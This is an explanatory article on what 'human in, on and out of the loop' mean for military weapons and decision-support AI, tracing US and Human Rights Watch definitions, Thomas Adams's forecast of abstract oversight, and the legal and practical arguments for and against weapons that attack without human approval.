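# Human in, on and out of the loop: human control of military AI and its drift toward abstract oversight

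## What in, on and out of the loop mean

Since the Second World War militaries have used weapons that carry out part of an attack by themselves, and they now describe human control over these weapons by a person's position relative to a "loop". The human is *in the loop* if the system can attack only after a person approves that attack. The human is *on the loop* if the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The human is *out of the loop* if nobody approves the attack or can stop it in time. Governments, officers, lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much control a military should keep and how much it can keep. In 2001, for example, Thomas K. Adams, a retired US Army officer, argued that the speed, numbers and complexity of machines would reduce people to giving general direction.

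The three phrases are less exact than they sound, mostly because people use the word "loop" for different things.

### The control loop and its supervisor

The word "loop" comes from control engineering. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. Engineers call this a closed loop because the result of each action affects the next measurement. A toaster is open-loop because it heats for a set time whatever happens to the bread.

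A person can do the thermostat's job in a control loop, as a helmsman does when he reads the compass, compares the heading with the ordered course and turns the wheel. If he looks away, the ship wanders. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article by a US Army lawyer, finds the phrase "human in the loop" as early as 1965, in a review of artificial intelligence that M. J. Pedelty wrote for NASA. Pedelty sorted control systems into closed-loop systems "without a human in the loop" and systems that contained one.

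That two-way division does not easily fit a helmsman whose ship has an autopilot. He no longer steers, but he still sets the course, watches the instruments and takes the wheel if something looks wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control, a term associated above all with Thomas Sheridan of MIT. A computer closes the loop moment by moment, as a person would under manual control, while the supervisor plans, gives instructions, monitors and occasionally intervenes. Much of the appeal is that one supervisor can look after several machines. "On the loop" is roughly the military name for the monitoring and intervening parts of the supervisor's job.

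Soldiers often take "the loop" to mean the "OODA loop", a description of combat by the American fighter pilot John Boyd as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The engineering phrase is older, as DiNapoli points out, but many writers now treat the two loops as one. Boyd's is much broader, since it includes everything a pilot perceives and decides in a fight, while the thermostat's is a mechanism inside a machine.

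### The steps of an attack

Military planners break an attack into a sequence of steps they call the kill chain. A simple version has six: find, identify, track, decide, fire and assess. Suppose a missile is flying toward a ship.

1. **Find.** A radar picks up an echo.
2. **Identify.** A person or a computer works out whether the echo is a missile, an airliner or a friendly aircraft, from its speed, its height and whether it answers an electronic challenge.
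3. **Track.** The radar follows the object and a computer predicts where it will be.
4. **Decide.** Someone or something selects this particular object as a target to attack.
5. **Fire.** The weapon aims and releases at the right moment. If it fires a guided munition, the munition then has to steer itself and detonate.
6. **Assess.** The ship's sensors show whether the missile is still coming. If it is, the sequence starts again, which is what makes it a loop.

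Machines can do all six, and have done some of them since at least the Second World War. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, give the example of the German *Zaunkönig* torpedo. A submarine crew found an enemy ship, chose it as the target and launched the torpedo. The torpedo ran straight for 400 meters, then switched on two underwater microphones and corrected the crew's aim by steering toward the noise of the propeller. Since then machines have taken on much of the work of identifying targets, ranking them, pointing them out to operators, timing the shot and setting off the warhead.

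The remaining dispute is mostly about the fourth step, choosing the specific target, and the firing that follows. For this reason Scharre and Horowitz consider it meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task it does alone. They also distinguish autonomy from sophistication. A land mine is a very simple device, yet once a soldier has laid it, no human chooses whom it kills. A missile with a far more sophisticated seeker may leave the choice of target entirely to the pilot.

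### Two sets of definitions

The best-known definitions of the loop terms for weapons come from *Losing Humanity*, which Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published in November 2012 as part of a call for a ban. Two days later, the US Defense Department issued its first policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which used its own categories. The current version is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It may change soon, since President Trump ordered the Pentagon on June 5, 2026 to rewrite it, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. International forums still have no agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

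| | Human Rights Watch, 2012 | Nearest US category, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The robot can select targets and use force only on a human command | *Semi-autonomous*: the weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected |
| On the loop | The robot selects targets and uses force, but an operator oversees it and can override it | *Operator-supervised autonomous*: the weapon selects and engages targets, and operators can step in and end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable |
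| Out of the loop | The robot selects targets and uses force with no human input or interaction | *Autonomous*: once activated, the weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator |

Human Rights Watch drew up this matching itself in its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), and pointed out that the bottom row does not fit because the American category of autonomous weapons includes supervised ones. A weapon belongs to that category if it needs no further human action, whether or not a human could still act, so an American official who calls a weapon autonomous is not saying whether anyone can stop it.

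Human Rights Watch uses the term "fully autonomous weapons" for all out-of-the-loop weapons and for any on-the-loop weapon whose supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. This definition depends on what the operator can actually do, whereas the American category of supervised weapons depends on what the designers meant operators to be able to do. The same weapon can therefore count as supervised under the American definition and fully autonomous under Human Rights Watch's.

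The categories also depend on what counts as selecting a target. In 2013 Human Rights Watch took the semi-autonomous category to include weapons that attack "types of targets" chosen by a person. The 2023 directive excludes that reading, since it counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group but not a particular model of tank. So a weapon that an operator sends against three tanks he has picked is semi-autonomous, but one he sends to destroy any tank of a given model in a valley is autonomous, even if it hits the same three tanks.

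The two vocabularies also cover different systems. Human Rights Watch classified unmanned robotic weapons. The directive also applies to guided munitions and crewed platforms, but it excludes mines, cyber capabilities and unarmed vehicles. A mine is out of the loop on any ordinary reading, yet the directive gives it no category. The 2023 text drew notice for dropping the word "human" before "operator", but it still defines an operator as a person (Human Rights Watch, 2023), so the change matters less than it seems.

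American policy does not use the loop terms. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the think tank CSIS that predates the policy's 2023 revision, says the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in it, and the revision did not add it. The department's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Yet NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying in 2026 that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is wrong about the text, and could be defended only if the official meant a much larger loop that a person enters by deciding to use the weapon.

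### One gun under three labels

Phalanx is the US Navy's close-in gun, a ship's last defense against incoming missiles. It combines a 20-millimeter rotary cannon with its own radars on a single mount. It is also a feedback loop in the engineering sense, because the radar tracks both the missile and the gun's bullets, and a computer uses the gap between them to correct the aim.

In manual use, the gun finds and tracks a threat, evaluates it and recommends firing, but an operator must press the button, so the human is in the loop. In supervised automatic use, the crew has set the gun to fire by itself at anything whose speed and course meet preset criteria. The human is on the loop, because an operator watches the console and can order the gun to hold fire. In fully automatic use, the gun runs in the same mode, but the human is out of the loop because the console is unattended or the engagement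 will be over before anyone can react. A system can therefore move from supervised to fully automatic use without any change to the gun, depending on whether an operator is watching and has enough time to stop it.

The US Army uses a land version of the gun, C-RAM, to shoot down rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target before it fires, but a former operator whom DiNapoli quotes said that this kind of involvement "starts to reach the limits of what humans can react to". Some critics conclude that even the person who presses the button is out of the loop.

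Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing defensive systems with a supervised automatic mode. They conceded that a supervisor might be too slow to prevent a wrong engagement but still able to shut the system down before the next one. Human Rights Watch does not class guns such as Phalanx as fully autonomous or ask for a ban on them. It regards Phalanx as automatic, meaning that it runs a fixed sequence against objects in a fairly orderly setting.

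A loop label therefore describes how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself. American policy partly reflects this. If a system has any mode in which it is meant to act as an autonomous weapon, it does not get the simpler approval route open to purely semi-autonomous weapons, even if crews rarely use that mode. But a change of orders would still be enough to relabel some weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons able to act autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

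### The drone and the radar hunter

An unmanned weapon can still have a human in the loop, though people often take "unmanned" to mean "autonomous". With the armed drones that became famous in the 2000s, a crew on the ground flies the aircraft over a radio link, watches its video, picks the target and releases the weapon. The crew is as firmly in the loop as the pilot of a bomber. What happens when the link fails is a separate design choice. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of the directive, prohibited a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that lost communications from starting to select targets that no authorized person had already chosen.

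The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds something to attack. Its crew launches it toward a broad area, where it flies a search pattern and dives into a radar of the right kind if it detects one. The crew chooses the class of target and the search area but does not know which radar the Harpy will hit, or whether it will find one, so the human is out of the loop for the choice of the specific target.

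In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz found no other weapon like it in service. The United States had one in the 1980s, an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, but retired it in the 1990s. It had also experimented with loitering munitions against tanks and radars but never deployed them.

### Which loop?

Harpy is harder to classify once it is compared with an ordinary air-to-air missile. In a long-range engagement, the pilot never sees the enemy aircraft. A computer displays a contact, mostly from radar, and the pilot uses its height, speed, identification signals and the general situation to decide whether to attack. After launch, the missile steers itself, sensing the target and adjusting its fins many times a second. In the case Scharre and Horowitz describe, the pilot can't guide it or call it back.

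Whether a human is in the loop of a "fire and forget" missile depends on which decision is meant. The pilot chooses the aircraft to attack, but the missile then steers itself and nobody can interrupt it. The U.S. Department of Defense goes by the choice of target and classes such missiles as semi-autonomous. A weapon can therefore count as in the loop although no one can stop it after launch, while an on-the-loop gun that chooses its own targets has a person ready to switch it off. "In the loop" is not simply a stronger form of "on the loop", because the two protect against different errors. Approval comes before the attack, while a veto comes only once the machine has begun.

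Some missiles lock on only after launch. They carry no data on the particular aircraft, but fly to a point in the sky, switch on their seekers and attack whatever fits their targeting criteria. Without the pilot's tactics, this would be close to what Harpy does. The pilot keeps control of the choice by launching so that, when the seeker switches on, the only aircraft in its view should be the ones he means to hit. The missile searches a small volume briefly, while Harpy searches a large area for a long time. Somewhere between these two cases, the weapon rather than a person begins to choose the target, but the directive's definitions set no distance or duration at which this happens.

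Whether a human is in or on the loop also depends on how much the loop covers. DiNapoli gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The driver is in the loop if it means driving the car, but only on the loop if it means controlling speed and distance. The same ambiguity affects the Air Force's planned robotic wingmen, unmanned jets for which a human pilot would be "calling plays", in the words of a former Air Force secretary. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regards a human who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. James Baker, in *The Centaur's Dilemma*, holds that a human is always in the loop somehow, because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine. Under Baker's definition, requiring a human in the loop would not rule out any weapon.

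DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to drop the metaphor and adopt meaningful human control, which requires that a person have enough information, time and power for the decision to be truly theirs. Writers who favor autonomous weapons also dislike the metaphor. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defense journal, objects that it suggests continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons lack. The objection is fair for artillery shells and the air-to-air missile. But much of the confusion goes away if speakers name the task, as Scharre and Horowitz do when they write of a human in the loop "for selecting and engaging specific targets". Rasmussen and Baker could then agree on the facts about a given weapon and argue about whether they are acceptable.

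### Software that only recommends

A person can make a decision and still depend on a machine for every reason behind it. AI decision-support systems are software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a person to approve. They sift images, signals and reports in the early steps of the kill chain, and do not fire weapons. In one exercise that DiNapoli cites, the US Air Force paired people with AI in an "accelerated kill chain" to measure how the machine could "support, not replace" the human decision-maker.

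A human is in the loop when a person approves each attack, whether that person spends an hour or a second on the evidence. DiNapoli objects that the loop terms set no minimum standard for the human's part, so someone who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on counts as being in the loop just as much as someone who understands the case.

American policy treats this software differently depending on whether it is part of a weapon system. If it is, and it cues or prioritizes targets for an operator who makes the selection, it counts as semi-autonomous. The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems, so a program that produces target lists at a headquarters can fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a loitering munition, although the definition depends only on what a system does. For example,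 a headquarters program might pick targets and send them straight to an ordinary missile battery without anyone approving them. Neither the program nor the battery is an autonomous weapon by itself, but together they select and engage targets without an operator, which meets the 2023 definition.

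## Adams's argument that human control will become abstract

A headquarters program that picks targets and sends them straight to a missile battery is close to what Thomas K. Adams expected in 2001. His article, *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, appeared that year in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College, which reprinted it in 2011.

Adams's article appeared when the US government already wanted more unmanned vehicles. The American war in Afghanistan had begun in October 2001, and in December President George W. Bush said in a speech that the military "does not have enough unmanned vehicles". Paul Mann of *Aviation Week* reported the speech and Adams's article together, in a piece that I. M. Esperto (2001) reposted on a forum for pilots. Bush was praising remotely flown aircraft such as the Predator, while Adams was writing about later systems that would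 replace their crews.

### The argument in steps

His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. War is leaving "human space", the part of the world that people can perceive with their own senses. This is a claim about history up to 2001.
2. The coming weapons will be so fast, small and numerous that they will make battle too complex for people to direct. This is a forecast.
3. Automated information systems will give people more data than they can absorb, so they will struggle to step in. This is an engineering claim about what networks deliver, joined to an assumption about how much a person can take in.
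4. A remotely controlled weapon depends on its operator, and the operator is also its most vulnerable part. This is another engineering claim, about one kind of design.
5. A military therefore has a reason to remove the operator. This is a claim about incentives.

Adams concludes that human control will become abstract oversight, in which people set the overall direction of a war through general orders, settings and limits, while machines decide on individual attacks.

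Adams makes two arguments. He argues first that people can't control individual attacks, because of the speed, numbers and data involved. He also argues that a military won't want them to, even where they can, because the operator is vulnerable. Either argument could be right even if the other is wrong. An operator with plenty of time may still have a radio link that the enemy can cut, and an operator with a perfect link may still be too slow.

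The phrase "human space" comes from Robert J. Bunker, a political scientist who studies how technology changes warfare. Adams says that for most of history, soldiers fought what they could see and hear, and even gunpowder only helped them launch projectiles at those targets. Radar changed this by letting crews fire at ships and planes that appeared only as green marks on a screen. Cruise missiles then flew whole missions on their own, and Phalanx could handle a whole engagement the same way.

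The history is sound, but it doesn't show that people stop making the decisions. A pilot who fires at a distant radar contact still chooses the target, though he can no longer check the radar picture by eye. The move out of human space therefore makes people depend on machines for their evidence. Adams needs the later steps of the argument to show that machines will also make the decisions.

Adams expected weapons to become "intelligence agents" that would search out and analyze targets, help with the decision to attack, choose and release munitions, and report the results. According to Mann's report, he regarded the difference between a machine that assists with an attack decision and one that makes it as "a matter of programming". Programming does determine whether a machine has permission to attack, as the modes of Phalanx show, but whether it will choose well is much harder to settle.

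The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, held that technology could equip the warrior but never replace him. Adams answered that computers had not begun to approach their theoretical limits. This reply is weak because it concerns speed and memory. The Joint Chiefs could accept it and still doubt a computer's judgment.

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people and machines each do better. Rebecca Grant, a defense analyst, revisited his lists in 2014 in Air & Space Forces Magazine. She thought machines had by then surpassed people at some of the tasks Fitts had assigned to people, such as storing data for long periods and detecting faint sounds. She wrote that most people would still give humans the advantage in improvisation, inductive reasoning and judgment. Choosing a target in a confused battle requires those abilities. AI has since made the human advantage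 in them look much less secure, which supports Adams's argument more than faster chips would.

Adams seems to be predicting this outcome more than advocating it. Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018), which argues against a ban on autonomous weapons, counts him among the military writers who make the case for such weapons "with some reluctance". Grant quotes him as writing that future generations may see tactical warfare as "properly the business of machines and not appropriate for people at all". This is a prediction about what other people will come to think, though it sounds like approval out of context. Grant uses it to illustrate the extreme version of the view that autonomy makes force more legitimate.

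### Why machines and not soldiers?

A year earlier, in *The Real Military Revolution*, Adams (2000) had started from the same flood of data but concluded that people would have more power. Adams imagined fighting in a city where every squad runs its own flying and crawling robots, whereas a whole brigade or division might once have shared a single Predator. Dozens or even hundreds of streams of information would come back at once. Trying to combine them in real time could be disastrous even for a platoon, and central command would be "someplace between difficult and impossible".

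More information doesn't solve this problem. Adams uses the military historian Martin van Creveld's term "information pathology" for a cycle in which complexity leads to specialization, specialists demand more information, and armies set up new offices to supply it, which adds to the complexity.

In the 2000 article, though, the decisions pass down to squads and individual soldiers. The Army was then testing Land Warrior, a kit that gave each infantryman a helmet eyepiece, a computer and two radios, and Adams thought such equipment might destroy the traditional military hierarchy. To show that order can survive without a commander, he described the "boids", simulated birds that the researcher Craig Reynolds had programmed with only three rules:

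- keep some distance from other objects;
- match the speed and direction of your neighbors;
- head for the center of the nearby group.

Boids scattered at random gather into a flock, flow around obstacles and regroup on the far side, although no boid leads and nobody programmed the flock as a whole.

Comparing this article with the 2001 article reveals a gap in Adams's argument. Data overload shows that a commander can't make every decision, but armies have always handled this by letting subordinates make some of them. To show that those subordinates should be machines, Adams has to show that the soldier on the spot is also too slow or too outnumbered. The case that people *can't* keep control therefore depends less on data overload than it appears to, and mostly on how much time they have and how many weapons each of them must handle.

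The comparison also shows that abstract control, as Adams forecasts it, would change a general's job rather little but remove the human judgment below him. Generals have always given broad direction. A division commander in 1944 didn't approve each shot, but somebody did, usually a young rifleman who could see what he was shooting at.

More recent writers describe the change in similar terms. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, sets out a scale of autonomy. Human judgment remains at every level, but as autonomy increases it shifts from deliberation at the point of action to system design and policy. Even partway up the scale, operators work with options that a machine has already selected.

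Grant cites a similar idea from engineers. A team led by Bruce Clough at the Air Force Research Laboratory defined a fully autonomous aircraft as one that receives goals from people, turns them into tasks and carries these out "without human intervention". The person who supplies the goals has real influence, and has more when the goals are specific. For example, "destroy the bridge at this location" leaves the aircraft far less to decide than "stop the enemy from crossing the river".

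### Why not protect the operator?

The second argument is that the military will remove the operator because the operator is both critical and vulnerable. But those are usually reasons to protect a part. A warship's radar is also critical and vulnerable, and navies shield it, carry spare parts and send escorts rather than go to sea without it.

A military can protect vulnerable operators instead of removing them. It can move them farther from the fighting, train backup crews, make the radio link harder to jam, or replace the radio with a cable, as both sides in Ukraine have done with some drones. To conclude that militaries will remove operators because they are vulnerable, Adams must also assume that the machine does the job well enough alone that removing them has fewer drawbacks than protecting them.

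To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a drone hits the right target on 90% of missions when its operator can reach it, and on 60% when it has to choose the target on its own. Suppose the enemy also cuts the link on half of all missions.

| Design | Calculation | Missions that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Operator always required; the drone gives up if the link fails | 0.5 × 90% | 45% |
| No operator | | 60% |
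| Operator while the link works; the drone chooses for itself if it fails | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% | 75% |

Requiring an operator to approve everything is a liability here, as Adams thought. But the mixed design still does better than the drone with no operator. If *h* is the success rate with an operator, *m* is the machine's rate alone and *p* is the chance that the link fails, the mixed design succeeds at a rate of (1 − *p*)*h* + *pm*. This is greater than *m* whenever *h* is greater than *m* and the link works at least some of the time.

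A fragile link is a good reason to build a weapon that *can* attack alone, but not yet a reason to remove the operator. Complete removal makes sense only if the operator adds nothing, or if the drawbacks of having one, such as delay, wages or radio signals that give away a position, outweigh what they add. The most obvious drawback is slowness, so the second argument depends on the first. The sums also count only successes, and a military that cares how many wrong targets it hits would have to count those separately.

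The mixed design should not much reassure defenders of human control, however, because the enemy determines whether a human is in the loop by choosing whether to jam communications. The 2012 American rule bars semi-autonomous drones from picking new targets after losing contact, which keeps the choice with a person but means accepting the 45% in the table.

Something like the incentive Adams described was visible in American planning by 2014, but it depended on the enemy. Grant pointed out that the Reaper drones over Afghanistan flew in airspace where few people could interfere with them, so their crews could stay in almost constant contact with them. Against an enemy able to hack or disrupt the satellite links, she wrote, full autonomy might be necessary. On this account, a military that expects to fight only weak enemies has little reason to do without the operator.

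### The robots that were due by 2010 and 2015

Adams took the plans of his day as signs that the change was close. In mid-2000 the Senate Armed Services Committee had added $246.3 million to its version of the defense bill to speed up work on unmanned combat systems. It wanted a third of all deep-strike aircraft, which attack far behind enemy lines, to be unmanned within ten years, and a third of ground combat vehicles within fifteen. Congress wrote both goals into law that autumn, with deadlines of 2010 and 2015.

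The military missed both by a wide margin. In 2010 the Air Force's long-range bombers, the B-52, B-1 and B-2, all still flew with crews aboard. The main hope for ground vehicles was the Army's Future Combat Systems, a planned family of networked vehicles, some of them robotic. Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) described it as a project to build a "robot army" ready for deployment by 2012. The Defense Department cancelled the program in 2009, and in 2015 the Army's tanks and infantry fighting vehicles still had crews inside.

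Robots did arrive in large numbers, but not the kind Congress had asked for. American forces had no robots on the ground when they invaded Iraq in 2003. They had 150 by the end of 2004, 2,400 a year later and about 12,000 by the end of 2008, according to Brookings' *Military Robots and the Laws of War*. Most were small machines for inspecting and disposing of bombs, not replacements for tanks.

The missed goals are limited evidence against Adams, because he hadn't set them and they didn't measure what he was predicting. The Air Force could have met its target with remotely piloted drones without any decline in human control. The drones of the 2000s needed whole squadrons of pilots and sensor operators on the ground. Grant reported in 2014 that every unmanned system in the Defense Department was still remotely operated and could run on automation only briefly and in emergencies such as a lost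 link.

The United States bought many remotely piloted drones, which counts against Adams's timetable. He had written that systems "already under development" would work "increasingly without meaningful human intervention", and that this was not a matter for "the remote science-fiction future". Eight years later, an Air Force plan still placed automatic target engagement somewhere between 2015 and 2025. But the drones fit his argument about operators, because they depend on the long, breakable communication links that he thought would push the United States toward autonomy.

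Adams was also wrong about how computing would advance but fairly close about the result. He expected molecular computers, one of which, the size of a grain of salt, might match 100 personal computers, and cheap supercomputing in devices as small as insects. Molecular computers never arrived, but conventional silicon chips improved so much that a phone today easily outperforms the desktop computers of 2001, and a small drone can carry substantial computing power.

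A few years earlier, Adams (1998) had been more careful, warning in *Radical Destabilizing Effects of New Technologies* that straightforward extrapolation from current developments "is almost always wrong". But in the same article he predicted general-purpose factories that would assemble almost anything, including weapons, molecule by molecule, and wrote that this too was "not science fiction". Nobody has built such a factory. His confidence that a technology is near therefore deserves little weight, but that doesn't undermine his reasons for expecting militaries to use it once it exists.

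### Doubts about the technology

Some of Adams's contemporaries thought the machines would not work as promised. John Gentry, a reserve lieutenant colonel who had served in Bosnia, made that case in *Doomed to Fail* (Gentry, 2002), published in *Parameters* a year after Adams's article. He criticized Joint Vision 2020, the Joint Staff's plan to win wars by knowing more than the enemy and knowing it sooner.

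Gentry complained partly that the networks were fragile. In January 2000, a computer failure that no enemy had caused nearly shut down the headquarters of the National Security Agency, the main American eavesdropping service, for more than three days. About 95% of military communications traveled over commercial networks. A Russian company sold a jammer for GPS, the satellite navigation system that guides most precision munitions, for less than $4,000, and some observers believed that $400 of parts from an electronics shop could block the signal within ten miles.

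This both supports and weakens Adams's argument. If links fail and jammers are cheap, a weapon that needs constant contact with an operator is a poor choice, as he said. But a weapon without an operator needs sensors and may also need GPS. In the 1999 war against Yugoslavia, hills, forests, clouds and rain regularly defeated American sensors, especially when the Yugoslavs also used deception. Removing the operator takes away one thing the enemy can attack but leaves several others, and it also takes away the person best placed to notice that something has gone wrong.

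Gentry's other, more fundamental objection was that sensors register physical objects and signals but can't identify human motives. That matters little when a missile is flying at a ship, but a great deal in operations like those in Somalia, Bosnia and Kosovo, where a man with a rifle may be a guerrilla, a policeman or a farmer guarding his goats. These operations may be just as complex as the battles Adams had in mind, but faster processing does little to reduce that kind of complexity.

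Gentry also doubted that the Pentagon could organize itself to build what it wanted. The services kept buying equipment only for their own use, and according to one report from late 2000, about $36 billion worth of planned equipment would not work with other systems. The later collapse of Future Combat Systems makes this look like one of his better points. But he was writing about the United States in 2002, and a different military, or the same one under more pressure, might do better.

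### Are people still decisive?

In a later reply, *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, Herr (2015) accepts that the technology works but denies that it makes people unimportant. Borrowing from Mark Twain, he writes that reports of man's obsolescence "have been exaggerated". He notes that analysts had already argued in the 1960s that human performance would matter much less in future combat.

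The air war over Vietnam shows why that decade is a good warning. American designers built the first F-4 Phantom fighters without a gun because they assumed guided missiles would destroy enemy aircraft. The missiles often missed, and pilots found themselves in close dogfights for which they had little training. Planners had stopped investing in people just when people were the limiting factor. The Navy set up its Top Gun school to teach dogfighting again, and its results improved sharply.

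Herr runs a consulting firm that specializes in human performance, so he has a stake in the answer. More importantly, one failed prediction is weak evidence that the next will fail. The missiles of the 1960s disappointed because they were unreliable, whereas Adams argues that people lose control when machines become very good. Showing that people "matter" also does little to rebut Adams, because programmers, planners and maintenance crews could all be decisive in a war in which nobody approves individual attacks.

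The Army War College is still publishing versions of Adams's thesis. An article in its online journal, War Room (2026), concludes that keeping people at the center of decisions in high-intensity warfare "will almost certainly not work". It compares the human decision-maker to two friends in an episode of *I Love Lucy* who take a job in a chocolate factory and end up stuffing chocolates into their mouths and hats when the conveyor belt speeds up. The conclusion runs against what the article describes as a popular view, that the future belongs to "humans with AI", a phrase associated with Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School.

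The claim applies only to some kinds of operation, since the same article says that humans with AI will probably do well in others. Presumably, a patrol in a quiet town could keep its human decision-makers, while a fleet under heavy missile attack could not.

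## The case for weapons that attack without human approval

Weapons that fire without anyone's approval are also easiest to justify when a fleet is under heavy missile attack. Adams was mostly predicting such weapons. Other writers have argued that militaries should have them, either because they would help win battles or because they might kill fewer civilians, though a weapon could easily do one without the other.

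### Crews, links and speed

Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), who both taught law at the US Naval War College, make the usual military argument in *Out of the Loop*. They expected the United States to stop keeping a human in the loop for lethal attacks. Like Adams, they argue that an enemy can cut the operator's link and that combat may become too fast for people. In their view, a military that still waited for human approval would always be reacting to its enemy's last move. They also point out that remote control takes a lot of people. By some estimates, one Predator drone needs at least 55.

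The staffing argument is weaker than it seems, because those 55 people do many jobs. A military could automate the flying and much of the analysis and still have one person approve each attack.

Weapons without crews also keep soldiers out of danger, and Schmitt and Thurnher see nothing in the law that requires an attacker to take risks. Remotely controlled weapons already protect soldiers in the same way, so autonomy makes them safer only where the alternative is to send a crew, for example because no radio link would keep working.

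By reducing the risk to a democracy's own soldiers, autonomous weapons may also make it more willing to go to war. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller defends these weapons, but in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) he calls this the most persuasive objection to them. He replies that most weapons developed in the past century have had the same effect.

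### The slow brain and flight MH17

In his Quillette defense of combat robots, Welsh objects to any rule that a person must approve each target. He writes that such a rule puts "the slow human brain at the centre of battlespace cognition". The person needs the right information in a usable form, and enough time to understand it and press the button. The rule therefore works only if the battle never requires too many decisions at once. Welsh expects wars to get faster, and thinks a country that insists on human approval may lose its next war. The 2026 War Room article reaches much the same conclusion about high-intensity warfare.

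This is a good argument about a salvo of missiles, but it is much weaker when the attacker chooses the moment, as in a planned strike on a bridge or a house.

Welsh also denies that human approval makes an attack safe. In July 2014 a human crew fired the missile that shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people aboard. Welsh claims that an up-to-date autonomous weapon could have recognized the airliner in 50 milliseconds by sending it an electronic challenge.

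MH17 shows that human approval does not guarantee a correct decision. But the case is at least as good an argument for giving crews better equipment as for removing human approval, because a machine can send an electronic challenge and leave the decision to a person. That equipment would have to distinguish airliners from enemy aircraft. A device that recognizes only friendly military aircraft gets no friendly reply from either, so a computer relying on it would have no more information than the crew did.

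### Arkin's robots without fear

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, makes a more ambitious claim, that machines could come to obey the laws of war *better* than soldiers do. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), gives six reasons:

- A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of the target.
- It can carry better sensors than human eyes and ears, such as radar that sees through walls.
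- It feels no fear, anger or frustration.
- It need not twist new information to fit what it already expects. Psychologists call this "scenario fulfillment", and it may have contributed to the disaster of 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner.
- It can combine more information, faster, before firing.
- Working alongside soldiers, it could watch how everyone behaves and report violations.

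Of these arguments, only those about emotion, fixed expectations and speed count against having a person approve attacks. The others don't, because a drone operator thousands of miles away is in no danger either, a person can also use data from better sensors, and a robot can report abuses without being armed.

Arkin's argument about emotion relies on a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and Marines who had served in Iraq. About 10% admitted mistreating noncombatants, and those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to have done so. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines thought that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. Only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the Marines said they would report a comrade who had hurt or killed an innocent person.

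These numbers are troubling, but "mistreating" here meant needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone, and autonomous missiles would replace few of the soldiers who did that. Most civilian deaths may instead result from misidentification. Heller cites one estimate that it caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of those in Afghanistan. Fear and anger presumably cause some misidentifications. But if the estimates are roughly right, a machine would save the most lives by recognizing people and objects better, which calmness alone doesn't enable it to do.

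Arkin is more cautious than many people who cite him. In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he thought machines would surpass soldiers "but not soon and not easily". His laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation. He wanted a moratorium on deployment until the technology met international standards. After that, he supported only narrow uses alongside soldiers, in wars between states. If machines did prove better, he thought there might be a moral duty to use them.

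### What the law of war requires

The law of armed conflict has rules about which weapons are lawful and rules about how attackers may use them. Schmitt and Thurnher read neither set as requiring a human decision for each attack. In their view, an attack's legality depends on whom and what it hits and how much care the attacker took beforehand.

A weapon is unlawful in itself if, for example, nobody can aim it at a military target. Some defenders of autonomous weapons compare them with the inaccurate Scud missiles that Iraq fired in 1991. Firing Scuds at cities was illegal, but the missile itself was lawful because Iraq could have fired it at troops in open desert. In the same way, even an autonomous weapon that can't tell a soldier from a civilian could lawfully attack a tank formation in remote desert, provided something keeps it from entering a town.

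Most of the dispute is about how these weapons would be used. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants and, when in doubt, treat a person as a civilian. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that designers could express doubt as a number. The estimated probability that a target is lawful would fall if the sensors detected a child-sized figure and rise if that figure fired a weapon. The machine would hold fire whenever a reasonable person with the same information would.

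Heller adds that the law mostly relies on visible signs. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even if he has no wish to fight, and to surrender he must show it by raising his hands or waving a white flag. Recognizing these signs is more like sorting images than working out what someone intends.

Heller accepts that a person can sometimes understand a scene better than a machine. Human Rights Watch has imagined a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and Heller agrees that a person would have the advantage there if the guns look real and she shouts nothing clear. But he thinks a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours, has just lost a friend and is under fire would probably make a serious mistake in the same situation.

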